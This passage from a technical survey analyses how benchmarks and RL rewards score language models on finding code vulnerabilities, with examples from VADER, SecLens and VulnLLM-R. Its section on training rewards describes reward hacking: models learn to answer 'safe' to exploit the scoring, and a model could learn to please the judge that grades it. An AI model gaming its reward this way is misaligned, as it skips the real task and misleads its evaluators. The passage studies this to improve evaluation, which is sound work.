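| 4 | Name the line with the root cause | 100 |
| 5 | Name the line that triggers the flaw | 100 |

Tasks 3 to 5 use the same 100 programs, which also appear in the first two tasks, so an evaluator can see how far a model gets with each program. Models scored above 80% on deciding whether code was vulnerable and choosing the type of vulnerability, but below 30% on the more detailed tasks.

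Part of that drop comes from the scales, because guessing gets about 50% on a balanced yes-or-no task but close to zero on naming one line in a long program. In the second task, the options are the true type, a more general type above it in the CWE hierarchy, two unrelated types and "no vulnerability". Random guessing scores 30% under the strict rule, which gives half a point for the general type, and 40% under the moderate rule, which gives a full point.

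The 80% also needs some caution, because all the samples from BigVul and Devign were labelled safe and a model could earn part of its score by recognising the style of those datasets. The later tasks also reveal the verdict, because asking which line caused the vulnerability implies that there is one.

OmniVul, a benchmark from Virginia Tech, covers 2,000 CVEs and tests models on 23 attributes, including detection, location and root cause, over several turns. On average, five models gave the right first answer less than half the time.

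### All parts required, or each part built on the last

*A New Framework for Cybersecurity Refusals in AI Agents* (2026) grades agents that find and exploit flaws such as SQL injection. A judge model gives one point only if the agent identifies the type of flaw and the affected endpoint (the address in the application that receives the attack) and shows that it understands how the attack works. A pass is easy to interpret, but an agent that misses one part gets zero, the same as an agent that finds nothing.

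*SecRTL-Bench* (2026) also gives partial credit, but its parts depend on one another. It tests models on RTL code, which describes the circuits of a chip. The model lists five candidate CWE types in order, names the vulnerable lines and then repairs the code, working from its own earlier answers at each stage. The correct type earns full credit if listed first, half if second and a fifth if fifth. Response D above would get a quarter, because it lists CWE-787 fourth. The combined score adds a term for doing well on both type and lines.

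An early mistake can lower a model's score twice, first at the stage where it occurs and again when it leads the model to the wrong lines. Letting mistakes carry over is closer to real work than correcting the model between stages, but it makes a low location score harder to interpret.

### Weights chosen by experts

*VADER* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) had security experts mark each response out of 10. They gave up to 2 points for the explanation, 5 for the repair, and 3 for the CWE type and a plan for testing the repair combined. At least two experts marked each response without knowing which model wrote it. Responses got no points for the verdict because all 174 cases are vulnerable, so the score does not measure false alarms.

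| Model | Total | Explanation | Repair | CWE type and test plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 54.6% | 55.5% | 54.6% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.6% | 56.0% | 52.8% | 53.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 52.3% | 53.7% | 52.3% | 51.7% |
| Grok 3 Beta | 52.0% | 53.7% | 51.4% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 50.0% | 53.5% | 49.1% | 49.8% |
| GPT-4.5 | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.2% | 48.7% |

In the paper's text, Grok comes last with about 44%, but the paper's table and the leaderboard on the *VADER* page of AfterQuery, the firm behind the benchmark, both give 52.0%.

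The weights had little effect on these totals. Without the repair marks, which fall outside detection, o3 and Gemini tie at 54.7%. For every model and every part, at least a quarter of the cases got zero and at least a quarter got full marks. The repair marks correlated above 0.97 with the marks for type and test plan. The paper concludes that models that classify flaws well also tend to fix them well. Alternatively, the other parts may be easy once a model has found the flaw. The same reviewers marked all the parts, so a good first impression may also have raised every mark.

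The ranking is uncertain too. Individual marks vary so widely that each model's average could be off by about 7 points either way, which is more than the 5.4-point gap between the first and last models.

### A 2026 rubric that asks for all four parts

In *SecLens*, Halder, Saxena and colleagues (2026) ask models for a verdict, a CWE type, a location and reasoning, with evidence of the source, the data flow and the sink. The benchmark has 203 vulnerable samples and a patched version of each, in ten programming languages. The prompt includes a hint about the category of flaw. A model can earn up to three points on a vulnerable sample, one each for the verdict, type and location, and one point on a patched sample, for the verdict.

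The benchmark asks for an explanation but gives it no points in this score. A wider set of 35 measures does include the explanation, but the relevant ones check only whether the response contains reasoning and evidence, not whether they are correct. Response B's false claim about a newline would therefore earn as much credit as Response A's correct explanation.

Halder and colleagues also combine the 35 measures in five ways, one for each of five roles in an organisation. Each role uses 12 to 16 of the measures, with its own weights. These are results for five of the 12 models when the prompt contained the code:

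| Model | Share of points | Head of security | Head of engineering | Autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 49.6 | 73.3 | 66.2 | 87.5 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 43.8 | 71.2 | 73.3 | 85.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 41.7 | 51.0 | 72.9 | 80.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.9 | 48.4 | 76.7 | 79.2 |
| Qwen3-Coder | 37.3 | 45.2 | 76.3 | 77.9 |

GPT-5.4 scored poorly under the head of security's weights because it flagged very little code. For broken access control, 80% of its reports were right, but it found only 10% of the flaws. The head of engineering's weights helped its score because they favour precision over recall.

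Much of that 76.7 has nothing to do with finding flaws, though. The engineering weights total 80, but 18 go to location measures that do not apply when the prompt contains the code, and 38 of the remaining 62 go to cost, speed, readable output and freedom from errors. The weights for an autonomous agent also favor completing tasks in the right format so heavily that all 12 models got an A, including Qwen3-Coder, which had the lowest F1 in seven of the eight categories of flaw.

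### Marks for safe code

A correct response to the patched program has no weakness or line to identify, so a rubric must either make safe samples worth less than vulnerable ones or give full marks for the single word "safe". The first option encourages a model to answer "vulnerable" when unsure, and the second encourages it to answer "safe".

Suppose a model assigns probability p to a function being vulnerable. Suppose also that when it flags a real flaw, it gets the type right half the time and the location right a fifth of the time. Under SecLens's scoring, flagging the function earns an average of p × (1 + 0.5 + 0.2), or 1.7p, and calling it safe earns an average of 1 − p. Flagging scores higher on average when p is above 37%.

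If every sample is instead worth one point in total, the verdict, type and location on vulnerable code are worth a third of a point each. Flagging then earns 1.7p / 3, where p is the probability that the code is vulnerable, while calling the code safe still earns 1 − p. Flagging now scores higher only when p is above 64%. The parts keep the same relative weights, but this rule favours cautious models, whereas the first favours models that flag a lot.

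A program that always answers "safe" would earn 203 of SecLens's 812 points, or 25%, when models must search the repository and all three points are available. The 11 models tested in that setting scored between 31.1% and 45.8%.

### When the rubric becomes a training reward

In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. If the rubric gives lazy answers an advantage, they raise the model's score, and training also makes the model write them more often.

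*VulnLLM-R* describes a further round of training, after the main one, with a reward that combined the verdict and the CWE type. Answers that got both right earned the highest reward, followed by answers with only the right verdict, then wrong answers, then badly formatted ones. This round used samples that the teacher models had failed to answer correctly. The model got worse, and its false negative rate rose sharply because it answered "benign" more often.

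The team suspects reward hacking, in which a model exploits the scoring rule instead of doing the task. The team used GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which takes each answer's score, subtracts the average for its group and divides by the spread. If every answer in a group gets the same score, the result is zero for all of them and the model learns nothing from that sample. To get the highest reward, a "vulnerable" answer must also name the vulnerability type, which is much harder than answering "benign".

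Invented scores of 3, 2, 1 and 0 for the four levels show how this might work in groups of eight answers:

| Code | Answers | Score | After comparison with the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerable | 8 safe | 1 | 0 |
| Vulnerable | 3 vulnerable, right type | 3 | +1.12 |
| | 3 vulnerable, wrong type | 2 | −0.16 |
| | 2 safe | 1 | −1.44 |
| Safe | 6 safe | 3 | +0.58 |
| | 2 vulnerable | 1 | −1.73 |

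In the second group, training slightly discourages answers that found a flaw but named the wrong type, as the team's explanation suggests. But it discourages "safe" much more, so the difficulty of naming the type cannot alone explain the drift. The other two groups may matter more. When the model misses a flaw in all eight answers, training does not correct it, while on safe code every false alarm lowers its tendency to flag. Training on unusually hard samples would make eight misses in a group more common. The team did not test another reward, so this explanation remains a guess.

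*From SFT to RL* compares four rewards with the same method, on a model of 4 billion parameters:

| Reward | How it is calculated | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict | +1 if right, −1 if wrong | Worse than before reinforcement learning |
| Type | +1 for a match that allows a direct parent or child, otherwise −1 | The model called nearly all code safe |
| Root cause | +1 if a judge model finds that the explanation matches the known cause, otherwise −1 | Steadier and more efficient training |
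| Specification | Weighted sum of type, location and reasoning | The most efficient training |

The type reward led to the same behaviour as in *VulnLLM-R*. The paper gives a similar explanation, that the model calls code safe because naming the vulnerability type is much harder.

The paper's data suggest that difficulty is only part of the reason. In a sample of 400 answers from the untrained model, 138 correctly called the code vulnerable. Only 16 of the 138 named the right type of vulnerability, and 7 of those 16 also identified the right cause. Another 8 had the right cause but the wrong type. A root-cause reward would therefore have gone to 15 answers and a type reward to 16, so the two were about equally hard to earn. They differ more in what they reinforce. Nine of the 16 type rewards would have gone to lucky guesses, with reasoning unrelated to the real flaw, from which a model can't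 learn much.

The specification reward uses the type as a gate. Before training, a language model writes a description for each sample of what a correct analysis should contain. A judge then gives three marks: r₁ for the type (1 or −1), and r₂ for the location and r₃ for the reasoning (0, 0.5 or 1 each). The reward is

R = 0.4r₁ + 0.2r₂ + 0.4r₃

The marks for location and reasoning distinguish between answers that name the right type of weakness. Response B, with the right type and line but a false cause, would get 0.6. Response A could get 1.0, because the judge checks for a description such as "buffer overflow", not a particular CWE number.

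The finished model classified both versions correctly in 21.1% of pairs when the judge also required the right cause, compared with 7.5% for the original model and 15.0% before reinforcement learning. The same small model trained with MARCO, an earlier method that rewards only the verdict, reached 11.5%. The paper credits the 21.1% to the specification reward but elsewhere names the simpler root-cause reward as its default.

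Using a judge model to set the reward risks reward hacking, because the trained model could learn to please that judge. When a different judge marked the same model, the result was almost unchanged, at 20.9%. The choice of judge still matters. In a check of 400 answers, GPT-OSS-120B, the judge used in training, made one mistake. GPT-4.1 mini wrongly accepted 59 answers, mostly ones with the right or nearly right type but wrong reasoning. Training with GPT-4.1 mini as the judge would have encouraged answers like B.

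### Unreadable answers and refusals

A scoring program can't extract an answer when a response doesn't follow the required format, or when a model declines to answer because the request looks like help with an attack. Suppose a benchmark has 200 samples, half of them vulnerable. A model answers 160 of them and gets 70% of those right. The other 40 responses are refusals or unreadable, split evenly between vulnerable and safe code.

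| Treatment of the 40 responses | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Leave them out | 112 of 160 | 70% |
| Count them as wrong | 112 of 200 | 56% |
| Count them as "safe" | 132 of 200 | 66% |

Counting unreadable records as "safe" gives the model credit for 20 patched samples that it never judged. Leaving them out, as with abstentions, can favour a model that produces them mainly on hard code. *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* left out Nemotron's unreadable records, so its error rates cover only about three quarters of Nemotron's attempts but nearly all of the other models' attempts.

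SecLens treats readable output as a separate ability. It records whether the grading program could read all, part or none of a response. For the autonomous-agent role, an unreadable response lowers three measures: parse success, format compliance and completing the task without help. These measures overlap so much that one stray character could lower a model's score more than missing a flaw would.

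Some formats also require evidence. *CIPHER* (2026), which uses a judge model to find cryptographic flaws in code, accepts only JSON, and its scorer discards any finding that lacks line numbers and a snippet copied exactly from the code. This makes invented code easy to catch, but a judge that correctly describes a real flaw and leaves out the snippet gets the same result as one that missed the flaw.

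### The order of verdict and explanation

A language model writes its answer from beginning to end, so each part can depend only on what comes before it. If the verdict comes first, the model chooses it before writing any reasoning, and the explanation may then be a justification for a guess. Putting the verdict last allows the model to base it on the analysis.

Benchmarks differ in whether they let a model write out its reasoning before it answers. VulDetectBench's first task allows only "YES" or "NO". *CIPHER*'s format puts the type, severity and confidence before the evidence and rationale, and its instructions forbid any text before the JSON. The record in *Correct Verdicts, Flawed Reasoning* puts the verdict last.

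The order of the fields probably matters less for models that reason privately before they answer, because they can settle on a verdict before writing the first field. For other models, Fan's experiments with mathematics problems suggest that the effect could be large, since letting weaker models reason freely before writing JSON recovered most of the accuracy they had lost to the format. An evaluator can test for this effect by running the same samples twice, once with the verdict first and once with it last. If the verdicts change, part of the score depends on the order of the fields.
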